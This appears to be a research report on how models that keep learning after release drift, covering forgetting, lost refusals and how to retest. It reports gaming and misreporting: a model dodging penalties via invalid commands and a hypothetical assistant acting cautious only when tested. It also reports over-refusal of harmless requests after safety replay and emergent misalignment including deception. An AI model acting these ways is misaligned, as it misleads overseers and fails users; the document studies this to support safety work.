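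### Is practice really what protects old abilities?

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters for forgetting. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, therefore varied only which model generated the training text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match an 8-billion-parameter teacher's token probabilities on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The teacher generated the answers in some runs, and the student generated them in others.

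The learning rate affected forgetting far more than whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. When the researchers varied the rate more finely on the arithmetic task, teacher-written text caused slightly less forgetting than the student's own text in nearly every comparison. Training on its own text did help the student with harder versions of the arithmetic problems.

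This result fits the forgetting law better than it seems to. The student was trained to match the same teacher in both cases, so it probably became a similar model whoever wrote the text. In *RL's Razor*, the supplied answers came from other models, such as DeepSeek R1, and training on them may have produced a quite different model. Learning rate alone can't explain the gap in that study, because its supervised and reinforcement runs covered similar ranges. Still, an operator who worries about forgetting should probably lower the learning rate before generating on-policy data.

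*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) suggests that distance alone doesn't determine forgetting. A harsh supervised run moved a model's outputs by 0.01093, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, and the model kept 83 percent of its old performance. A second model learned on-policy from the damaged one and moved by 0.01092, but kept 95 percent. The experiment was small and used a different measure of distance, so it doesn't refute the KL result.

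The older tests may also have been too easy. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that one influential study used datasets published two to seven years before the model it tested, so the model may have seen similar material in pretraining. They built a sequence of five newer tasks for models that handle images and text, including ones on medical books, navigation and financial charts. Models trained on these tasks with standard reinforcement learning did forget, and adding GRPO's usual KL penalty made learning worse without preventing the forgetting.

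In their view, the penalty fails because it measures divergence on the new task, while forgetting happens on the old one. They prove that the loss in average reward on an old task is at most

B √(H D / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, the average reward can fall by at most 0.1. No such guarantee follows from divergence on the new task unless the tasks are similar. Nearness on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign but not a promise that nothing else has changed. The researchers' own remedy, which resists movement in the weights that earlier tasks changed most, reduced forgetting without any old data.

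### The model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, but much of what people want a model to learn comes as examples or documents. Self-distillation, which did best in the test with a hundred hostile conversations, can use these for on-policy training. The model answers a question without seeing a worked example, and training moves its token probabilities on that answer towards those of a copy that has the example in its prompt.

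*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on a model's own outputs reduces forgetting, mainly using Qwen2.5 7B. On a tool-use task, the model solved 42 percent of problems alone and all of them with a relevant example in its prompt. Its outputs with the example were 0.68 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the examples. The model with an example in its prompt was therefore a good teacher that stayed close to the starting model.

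The researchers then trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical reasoning in turn. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next.

Self-distillation also taught the model new facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, it answered 89 percent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9 percent after continued pretraining on the articles. (In the experiment with twenty invented facts, on-policy distillation likewise beat distillation on fixed answers but did worse than supervised training on varied examples.)

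The method depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It took about four times as long to run. It also struggled to produce large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model that answers directly to reason step by step first, because the teacher stays close to the student.

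### When self-distillation goes wrong

A longer sequence of training domains gave a much worse result. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. They compared GRPO with SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher receives feedback or a correct solution.

SDPO learned faster at first, raising the mathematics score from 32.7 to 56.4 percent, while GRPO raised it to 44.7. But after all four stages, SDPO's mathematics score was back down to 34.4 percent, and its tool-use score had fallen to 9.9 percent, from 48.9 before training. When the teacher followed the student more quickly, SDPO's performance collapsed to near zero after the third stage. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

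The three-answer example suggests why. A teacher given a solution ending in B will favour B, although A is just as correct, so the student moves further than it needs to. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the self-distilled target is at least as far from the starting model, in KL divergence, as the nearest model with the same success rate. The extra distance is the sum of the differences at each token, so every pattern of phrasing or layout that the student copies from the teacher adds to it.

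A teacher that is updated during training can make this worse, because it picks up the student's mistakes and passes them back. Updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score after mathematics training from 65.3 to 71.8 percent. The tasks, the help the teacher gets or the number of stages may explain the difference from the success with three skills, but no experiment has separated these factors. On-policy data does not always prevent forgetting.

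### No method is best for every kind of change

The benchmark *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, rewrite the model's prompt or notes. Two use supervised training or self-distillation, and two use reinforcement learning or a related method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The last two compress text into a small trainable memory or make temporary weight updates. The benchmark's agent test uses only ACE and supervised fine-tuning.

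| What changes | What worked | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| The task (tool use, then finance, then biology) | Self-distillation alone ended at or above the untrained score on all three | GEPA improved greatly on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Facts in Wikipedia, month by month | GEPA learned the most new facts, and GRPO did best among methods that retrain the weights | Self-distillation halved the score on facts that had not changed |
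| A noisy trend (share prices after company reports) | Self-distillation and compressed memory predicted later years best | GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse at later years |
| A mail app that the agent itself alters | ACE's notes and supervised fine-tuning both helped | Success still fell steeply as tasks got longer |

GEPA's drop in performance on finance shows that forgetting doesn't require a change in the weights. The model still had its earlier ability, but the new prompt no longer elicited it. Restoring the old prompt would presumably restore the performance.

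Some of these rankings are fragile. The share-price test had only 50 reports per year, so chance can move a year's score by about 7 points. The benchmark's self-distillation used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, instead of a copy with helpful text in its prompt, so the student had less to learn from it. Each stage lasted only about 16 training steps. When the researchers removed trivial edits from the Wikipedia data and gave partial credit, self-distillation no longer made the model worse on unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the new ones either. GRPO did teach it some of them, and it scored about 0.22 on the last month's changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

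The Wikipedia test still exposes a difficulty for any method that keeps a model close to its earlier version, because the model sometimes has to give up an old belief that is wrong. A method that is good at accumulating skills may therefore be poor at correcting facts, and an operator who needs both will probably use more than one method.

### What happens in long runs?

A model trained on its own outputs for long enough can lose the variety in its answers that this training depends on. GRPO trains a model by comparing its answers to the same question, so if they all get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Researchers measure variety with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs and low when it nearly always gives the same one. In the three-answer example, entropy falls from 0.94 to about 0.19 nats by the time accuracy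 reaches 99 percent.

This loss doesn't happen in every run. In the self-distillation experiments on single skills, the trained models kept their lead even when each model got up to 128 attempts per question. This means they had not simply narrowed to their most likely answers, though those runs were short.

Nvidia's ProRL project tested much longer runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that continuing a run did not always help. In one case, scores on programming problems suddenly dropped. In others, progress stalled while the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The reference model is a frozen earlier version, and training penalises the current model for moving away from it. The researchers restored progress with a hard reset, which makes the current model the new reference and clears the optimizer's running averages.

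Resets did not end the problem. *BroRL* (2025) reports that a later version of the ProRL model stopped improving after 3,000 steps and got worse with more of the same training. The researchers then raised the number of answers per question from 16 to 512. After about 98 hours, the model had overtaken the one that continued with 16 answers for about 134 hours. It finished with 63.0 in mathematics and 54.2 in programming. The 16-answer run scored 62.1 and 52.3 after about 56 hours, then stalled and got worse.

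Generating more answers probably helps because it makes at least one success more likely. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, it has a 15 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a 99 percent chance in 512. The stall was partly due to a shortage of useful examples, and more computing power could produce more of them. However, the improvement was small, and it doesn't show that a run can continue indefinitely.

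### Near the last model, far from the first

Staying close to the starting model restricts some kinds of drift much more than others. In the idealised case, the smallest KL divergence from the starting model needed to reach full accuracy is −ln p, where p is the model's initial success rate. That is 0.51 nats if it already succeeds 60 percent of the time, 4.6 nats at 1 percent and 13.8 nats at one in a million. A model can therefore become reliable at a task it already completes about half the time while staying very close to the version that was tested. An ability it almost never shows requires a much larger divergence, and is also hard to train because the model's own attempts produce hardly any successes to reinforce.

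But this limits only a single run, and a model that trains on the job goes through many. Suppose it responds in a certain way to 1 percent of requests, and successive runs raise that to 5, 20, 50 and 80 percent. The KL divergences of each version from the previous one are 0.04, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.19 nats, which add up to 0.60. The divergence of the last version from the first is 3.19 nats, more than five times that sum. Each run also makes the next one easier, because a response that was too rare to reinforce becomes common enough.

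A penalty that always compares the model with the tested version would measure the full 3.19 nats. A hard reset replaces the tested version with the latest one, so the penalty then measures only the change since the reset. Nvidia's researchers used resets because they made further progress possible, so a developer who wants the model to keep improving has a reason to use them too.

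## Does forgetting hold back dangerous change or add to it?

A model could become more dangerous even if forgetting kept its average capability near the tested level. It could get better at one harmful skill while getting worse at others, or keep its skills but forget its training to refuse harmful requests.

### One skill up, the average down

In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 25 skills and finds an average score of 70, but a score of only 40 for hacking into computer systems. The model then trains on the job for a year. Its hacking score rises to 60, each of the other 24 scores falls by 5 points, and the average drops to 66.

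Average capability stayed within its limit, but the skill that matters most for safety grew by half. Forgetting also made this growth harder to notice. Without forgetting, the 20-point gain would have raised the average by 0.8 points, which might have led a careful developer to investigate. The more a model forgets, the more one skill can improve before the average reaches any given limit.

### Harmless training and lost refusals

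Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so anything it learns during deployment comes afterwards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the loss of a last-mover advantage, because safety training would no longer be the last thing to shape the model.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same effect after training on mathematics problems, sentiment labels and code, and treated it as catastrophic forgetting.

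In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open chat model from 2024, on only 100 everyday instructions with harmless answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 6 to 75 percent, while its score on the MMLU exam fell from 69 to 55. In Qwen2.5-7B, compliance rose from 7 to 64 percent, while the MMLU score fell only from 74 to 70.

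Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. After training on about 10,000 more examples of refusals, the Llama model refused every harmful request in the test, but training on 100 harmless examples then made it comply with 60 percent of those requests.

Conflicting gradients explain only part of the damage. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 harmless examples that should have conflicted least with safety. After training on them, the original Llama model still complied with 53 or 67 percent of harmful requests, depending on how they measured conflict, compared with 76 percent after training on 100 random examples. They think refusals depend on a few sensitive directions in the last layers. The retrained model still showed signs of a tendency to refuse, but the tendency to comply had become stronger. Like much other forgotten material, the refusals could be recovered, in this case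 with ten safety examples.

A low-rank adapter delayed the loss. With an adapter, the Llama model complied with 2 percent of harmful requests after 100 examples and 45 percent after 5,000, and its MMLU score was still 65. Full fine-tuning on the same 5,000 examples produced 71 percent compliance but an MMLU score of 28, barely better than guessing. The adapter protected the model's knowledge much better than its refusals, which may make the resulting model more dangerous than the fully fine-tuned one, which complied more often but retained less knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B, also trained with an adapter, complied with only 9 percent of harmful requests after 5,000 examples.

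A model that learns on the job would go through many such runs. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained three small open models to complete code, summarize German texts and answer science questions, with 5,000 harmless examples for each task. They merged a new adapter into the model after each task and tried all six task orders. The table shows how many of 240 harmful requests the models complied with.

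| | Before training | After three tasks (average) | Range over the six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% |

Meanwhile, the Llama model's code score rose from about 7 to 53, and by the end the models had lost on average no more than 2.3 points on earlier tasks. An operator who tested only the three tasks would have seen a model that learned well and forgot almost nothing.

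The damage also depended on what the model had learned before. The Llama model's compliance rose to only 10 percent when it was trained on science questions first, but ended at 48 percent on average when it was trained on them last. A developer therefore can't work out the combined effect of several updates by testing each one separately and adding up the results.

Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* mentions an extreme case in which someone trained OpenAI's open chat model gpt-oss-20b on a small collection of web text, which turned it back into something like a raw text predictor. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning generally pulls models back toward their behaviour before safety training, and that larger models revert more.

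Replay can prevent the loss if the replayed material includes safety examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers to each task's training data. When they trained on these answers and also kept the model's outputs close to the original model's, the Llama model ended up complying with only 1.1 percent of harmful requests and learned the tasks just as well. But Mistral-7B became too cautious, refusing 62 percent of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 13 percent.

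Keeping the outputs close to the original model's, without training on the supplied answers, caused much less over-refusal. It left Llama at 4.9 percent compliance but Mistral at 47 percent, because the original Mistral was already unsafe. With either method, the operator has to protect the refusals deliberately. Replaying general text chosen to preserve knowledge might not protect them.

### Bad habits that spread

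Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of these answers advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, looked for it in eight open models, each of which they trained separately on 13 narrow datasets. They tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, with 3,202 test items, and left out items on the subject of the training data. If r is the share of answers that show a misbehaviour, their measure of change is

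Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

For example, a rise from 10 to 37 percent gives 0.27/0.9 = 0.3. The table shows averages over all 13 datasets for six of the models.

| | Shift in misbehaviour (Δ) | Change in capability | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 points | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
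| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B changed a good deal in behaviour but hardly at all in capability, so a limit on capability would not have limited the change in behaviour. Ministral-3-14B is a less clear case, because part of its apparent misbehaviour may reflect lost competence.

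The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the adapters reached attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, so it may have been harder to change with this method. Gemma-4-31B still had a shift of 0.425 for deception, which would raise a starting rate of 50 percent to 71 percent.

An average can hide changes in propensities just as it can hide a gain in one skill. Many earlier studies summarized a model's behaviour with a single score from eight questions. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on those questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20.

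The size of the effect remains uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to cure it almost at once, but this was largely due to answer length. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once and relied on AI judges. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which of its answers would become misaligned, which suggests that the effect is not random.

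Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and these models' behaviour hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues used adapters and went through the data only once, which is much gentler than Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning. This may explain why refusals collapsed after harmless training in Guo and colleagues' study. An operator who updates a model gently on good data probably faces little risk of emergent misalignment.

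But data from real work won't always be good. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that some jobs reward bad habits. For example, people who bill by the hour become less honest about their time. A model trained to do well at such a job could learn the same habits. Cursor's Composer has already learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands and asking needless questions.

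### Why refusals are easier to lose than skills are to gain

Experiments described here and earlier show how much data different changes take:

| Change | Training data |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat stops refusing harmful requests | 10 examples |
| Llama-3.1-8B goes from 6 to 75 percent compliance | 100 harmless examples |
| Llama 3 8B learns the contents of 265 texts | 455 million tokens |
| Llama 2 7B becomes better at programming through continued pretraining | 20 billion tokens |

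At 200 tokens each, 100 examples contain 20,000 tokens. The busy user in the earlier worked example supplies that much in under two hours, but would take 800 years to supply 20 billion tokens. An organisation of 1,000 such users would take almost ten months.

The gap is so large because a few bits can redirect abilities a model already has, and a chat model can already write both a refusal and a harmful answer. Having little data per instance therefore does almost nothing to keep a model from losing its refusals.

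Some skills are quick to learn. A dangerous skill that a model can already almost perform might improve as quickly as rule-following did in Fallah and colleagues' test with a hundred hostile conversations.

### Does a dangerous task need everything intact?

The best reply to the example of 25 skills is that serious harm usually takes many steps. An attack on a company's network requires planning, patience, programming and the ability to recover from mistakes, and a failure at any point can end the attack. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps with probability p completes the whole task with probability p³², which is 52 percent when p is 98 percent and 19 percent when p is 95 percent. A loss of three percentage points in every skill would look minor on most tests, but it would cut the chance of a successful attack by almost two-thirds.

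This calculation assumes that the model gets one try at each step. If it can notice a failure and try once more, a 95 percent chance of success per try gives it a 92 percent chance of completing all the steps.

Training can also make the model more dangerous overall if it improves the weakest step and causes only mild forgetting elsewhere. Suppose the model succeeds at 31 of the steps 98 percent of the time but at one difficult step only 40 percent of the time. It then completes 21 percent of attacks. If training on the job raises the difficult step to 60 percent, the model will complete more attacks than before unless its success rate at each of the other steps falls by more than about 1.3 points.

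Tests of hacking give the argument some support. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but in the long attack it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. Skill at separate tasks was evidently not enough to do well in the long attack, but AISI can't tell whether models stall because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they can't keep a long plan going.

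Results for another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, suggest the opposite. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it achieved a full exploit in none of 41 tasks, while leading US models did so in 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. A model can lack a difficult skill and still finish a long attack that doesn't require it, and an attacker may need only one success.

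These comparisons are between different models, and no published study seems to have tested the same model on such a task before and after it forgot something. The fine-tuning studies are only indirect evidence. Guo and colleagues' judge rated whether an answer was unsafe, not whether it would have worked, and a model that scores 28 on MMLU would probably be of little use to a criminal. Several of Domingues and colleagues' models lost coherence in their answers, which would also make long tasks harder.

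But the ability to complete long chains of steps also makes a model useful at work. If a model kept failing halfway through its tasks, its operator would repair it with replay, a lower learning rate or an adapter, and the repaired model would be better at long attacks too. Forgetting would protect people mainly from models too damaged to be worth running. It would do little to prevent harms that take only one step, such as lying to a customer or answering a dangerous question.

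### Relearning what the developer left out

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing text about it from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking material before it released the model's weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a model that learns in use could pick up the missing knowledge after release. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which would be harder to detect than a dataset uploaded for fine-tuning.

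In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing about 8 percent of the documents to exclude knowledge related to biological weapons. They then tried to reverse the filtering by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models resisted relearning it throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge at all, so ordinary work in unrelated fields probably wouldn't either.

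Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got a far less reassuring result in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical text from the training data of a one-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model could predict such papers as well as one trained on unfiltered data. If the busy user worked in medicine, they would supply that much text in one working day.

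The two results differ by a factor of more than 3,000, partly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical prose, and a model can improve at that by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions about the subject, which is closer to measuring what would help someone cause harm. Their models were also larger.

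Developers can make relearning harder. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to take one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical text. Their billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as without these steps. Their smallest model needed only three times as many.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this worsened medical prediction as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30.

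Filtering can also fail without any change to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about the missing subject well when the relevant passage was in the prompt. A frozen model with a search tool or stored notes could therefore use knowledge that it never learned. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of such text stopped the models from using the passage, but no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

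None of these experiments tested a model that learns from its users, so the claim about learning in use is still an inference. The inference is weakest for a private copy that works in an unrelated field, and strongest for a shared model that trains on everyone's text. A service with a million users takes in 100 billion new tokens every working day, by the generous estimates in the earlier example. The 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would be 0.3 percent of one day's text, so the operator would have to filter the updates as carefully as the original training data.

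## How far can a model change before it should be tested again?

Careful choice of data and gentle training can preserve much of a model's safe behaviour, but an operator can only tell whether they worked by testing the updated model. A full evaluation can cost more than the update, so an operator who makes frequent updates needs a rule for when to repeat it.

### Why a test result expires

Safety testers normally examine a model with fixed weights, and users then get the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the test result stays valid only because the weights don't change. If the model learns from its users, the testers have examined only the first of many versions.

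The essay's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months it could drift in several ways:

- It learns to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons.
- Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so it learns to refuse less often.
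- It learns to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behaves more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

None of this requires an attacker. The essay has no measurements, but the second scenario is easy to believe, since 100 harmless examples undid most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals.

The essay proposes a drift bound, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the tested version. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The essay doesn't specify which distance to use, and it notes that none of its proposals is fully developed.

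If a model learns from everything it processes, frequent testing may teach it to pass the tests. An operator can prevent this by testing a copy and then deleting it, as researchers do when they probe for plasticity loss. But if the operator always uses the same test and releases only the versions that pass, this selection still favours models that do well on that particular test.

The essay also suggests checking the model's internals after each batch of updates to see whether the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there. This might not be enough, because Guo and colleagues' retrained Llama model complied even though traces of its tendency to refuse remained.

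### Testing the path as well as the starting point

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that nobody can repeat every test after every update, especially when each user's copy learns separately. They propose testing how a model changes instead. They describe a model by its behavioural profile, a list of its capabilities and propensities, and call the profile's path over time a trajectory.

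Before release, developers would run copies of the model through long series of sandbox sessions with simulated users who react to what the model does. Some sessions would be hostile. At intervals, developers would pause the learning and measure each copy's profile. The results would show which profiles the model can reach and how likely it is to reach each one. After release, a monitor trained on the sandbox records would forecast how a deployed copy's profile will change and estimate the uncertainty of that forecast.

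Two obstacles could defeat this plan. One is chaotic sensitivity, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If the gap between two nearly identical copies doubled every day, a gap of 0.1 percent would grow to about 100 percent in ten days. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten more days. Changing only the order of the training sets greatly changed how often Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama model complied with harmful requests, which is some evidence that small differences matter but doesn't establish that they grow exponentially.

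The other obstacle is that a model may have several possible end states, called attractors, and settle into one that never appeared in the sandbox. If 2 percent of deployed copies end up in a harmful state, there is a 67 percent chance that none of 20 sandbox runs will reach it. Even if the sandbox resembled real use perfectly, a 95 percent chance of reaching that state at least once would require about 150 runs.

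Pacchiardi and colleagues don't claim that real systems have either problem. One clear example would prove that a problem exists, but ruling one out is much harder. They want evaluators to start with today's systems, which already learn within conversations and through stored notes. They also want developers to make updates easier to predict and to add circuit breakers that pause or undo learning when necessary.

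Their questions for such tests include whether a system's capabilities and propensities can grow indefinitely and, if not, how far they can go. The argument for limited drift assumes that growth soon stops, but these tests are partly meant to find out whether it does.

### What should trigger a new test?

Until such forecasts exist, operators need a simpler way to decide when to retest. Counting updates is easiest, but a count doesn't reflect what the updates contain, and a single update may barely change a model or may remove its refusals. The onset law for plasticity loss would be no better as a trigger, because it predicts when a model starts to learn more slowly, not when it becomes dangerous.

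Counting training tokens accounts for the size of each update but ignores its content. The 100 harmless examples that undid Llama-3.1-8B's refusals contained about 20,000 tokens, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' small model forgot almost nothing over far larger batches of similar web text. A limit low enough to catch the first case would require retesting a busy user's copy every two hours.

The distance the weights have moved is easy to compute and requires no test questions. But direction matters too, and in Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, weight distance predicted forgetting much worse than KL divergence did.

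KL divergence measures outputs, so it is closer to what matters, but it depends on the requests over which the operator averages it. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks help with a biological weapon. The model goes from complying with 1 percent of these requests to complying with 99 percent, and nothing else changes. Counting only whether the model complies, the divergence on those requests is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) = 4.5 nats

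Averaged over all requests, the dangerous change produces a divergence of 0.000045 nats. Harmless fine-tuning on tool use moved Qwen2.5 7B by 1.26 nats, so any threshold that allowed ordinary learning would miss the dangerous change. An operator would have to measure divergence separately on dangerous requests, and would still miss changes on subjects nobody thought to include.

A small fixed test looks directly at behaviour. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to score one, for systems that can answer a request, decline it, pass it to a person or take an action. If g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, the drift from one version to the next is

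D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

D is the share of requests whose outcome changes. A change may be an improvement, so D only identifies requests for someone to inspect. It does not measure changes in the content of an answer, such as working exploit code in place of general advice, unless someone also scores the answers.

D also measures change only from the previous version. At one update every five hours, a model goes through about 33 versions a week. If each changed the outcome of a different 1 percent of requests, a third of all outcomes could change in a week without D exceeding 1 percent. D should therefore measure change from the version that had the full evaluation.

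A short test also misses rare changes. If none of 300 randomly chosen requests changes its outcome, the operator can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 1 percent of all requests would change. In the earlier example of a service with a million users and 50 million tasks a day, that could still mean up to 500,000 changed outcomes daily.

An operator could sensibly combine these measures by running a short test and measuring KL divergence on dangerous requests after every update, always comparing against the fully tested version, and repeating the full evaluation if either result moves too far. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that testers can keep much of the old evaluation, such as task definitions and scoring rules, but need new evidence about the outputs whenever the model changes materially. It also recommends rotating the held-back questions, which would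 make it harder for a model to adapt to the test.

A time limit is a useful backstop when new evidence is the main trigger for retesting. Participants at a workshop on models of AI risk, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), generally agreed that substantive new evidence, and not only fixed dates, should prompt a revision. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a company that waits until it notices a jump in capability may find that the jump is already too large for its safeguards.

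The operator also has to decide in advance what happens when a trigger fires. For AI systems that model the physical world, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) suggests freezing the learning, going back to an earlier version, restricting where the system operates or requiring human review. It found little direct evidence that automatic re-certification works for systems that keep updating. An update that improves the score still needs safety tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, says nobody should release an update merely because it raises the average benchmark score, since learning from field data can improve performance while weakening limits that engineers had already validated.

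### What current rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has fairly detailed rules on this. Companies can sign it voluntarily as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company that has signed to do the following:

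- Run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies. They may depend on time, training compute or user access, among other things.
- Update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example is further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities.
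- Complete a new full risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that makes such an update necessary.
- Update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for example if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

The code covers propensities as well as capabilities, so it would apply to a model that lost its refusals without learning anything new. But it sets no numerical threshold for a material change. A model updated every five hours goes through almost 900 versions in six months, and each update might be too small to matter by itself. The code's test is whether the company's earlier case still holds, which suggests that small changes should be counted together. It is less clear whether a habit picked up from users is a "deliberate change", because the company chose to let the model learn but did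 not choose what it learned.

Companies' frameworks leave similar room for judgment. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calls for a new evaluation if a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Guo and colleagues' Llama model would not have met that condition, because its knowledge score fell, even though it complied with harmful requests more often.

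OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that risk assessment "may take place" at any stage, including after release. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its case for a model's safety. Its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also remains in use. That framework includes scalable tests for frequent model updates and lets the company revisit an assessment when new data appears, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. These rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite them.

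Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company's Risk Reports describe the safety of its models "at the time of publication". In its recommendations for the whole industry, the policy also says that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a developer wouldn't need a new one for each release. For a model that learns in use, such an analysis would have to cover every version the model could plausibly become. Pacchiardi and colleagues' sandboxes are meant to provide that kind of evidence.

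### Limits by accident and limits by design

Forgetting, plasticity loss and scarce data limit drift, but nobody chose these limits or knows exactly how much drift they allow. They also make the product worse, so operators have a commercial reason to remove them. A developer can instead build in a limit, for example by discarding each update when the task ends or by penalising divergence from the tested version. An operator can remove a built-in limit too, but only by a deliberate act that an auditor could look for.

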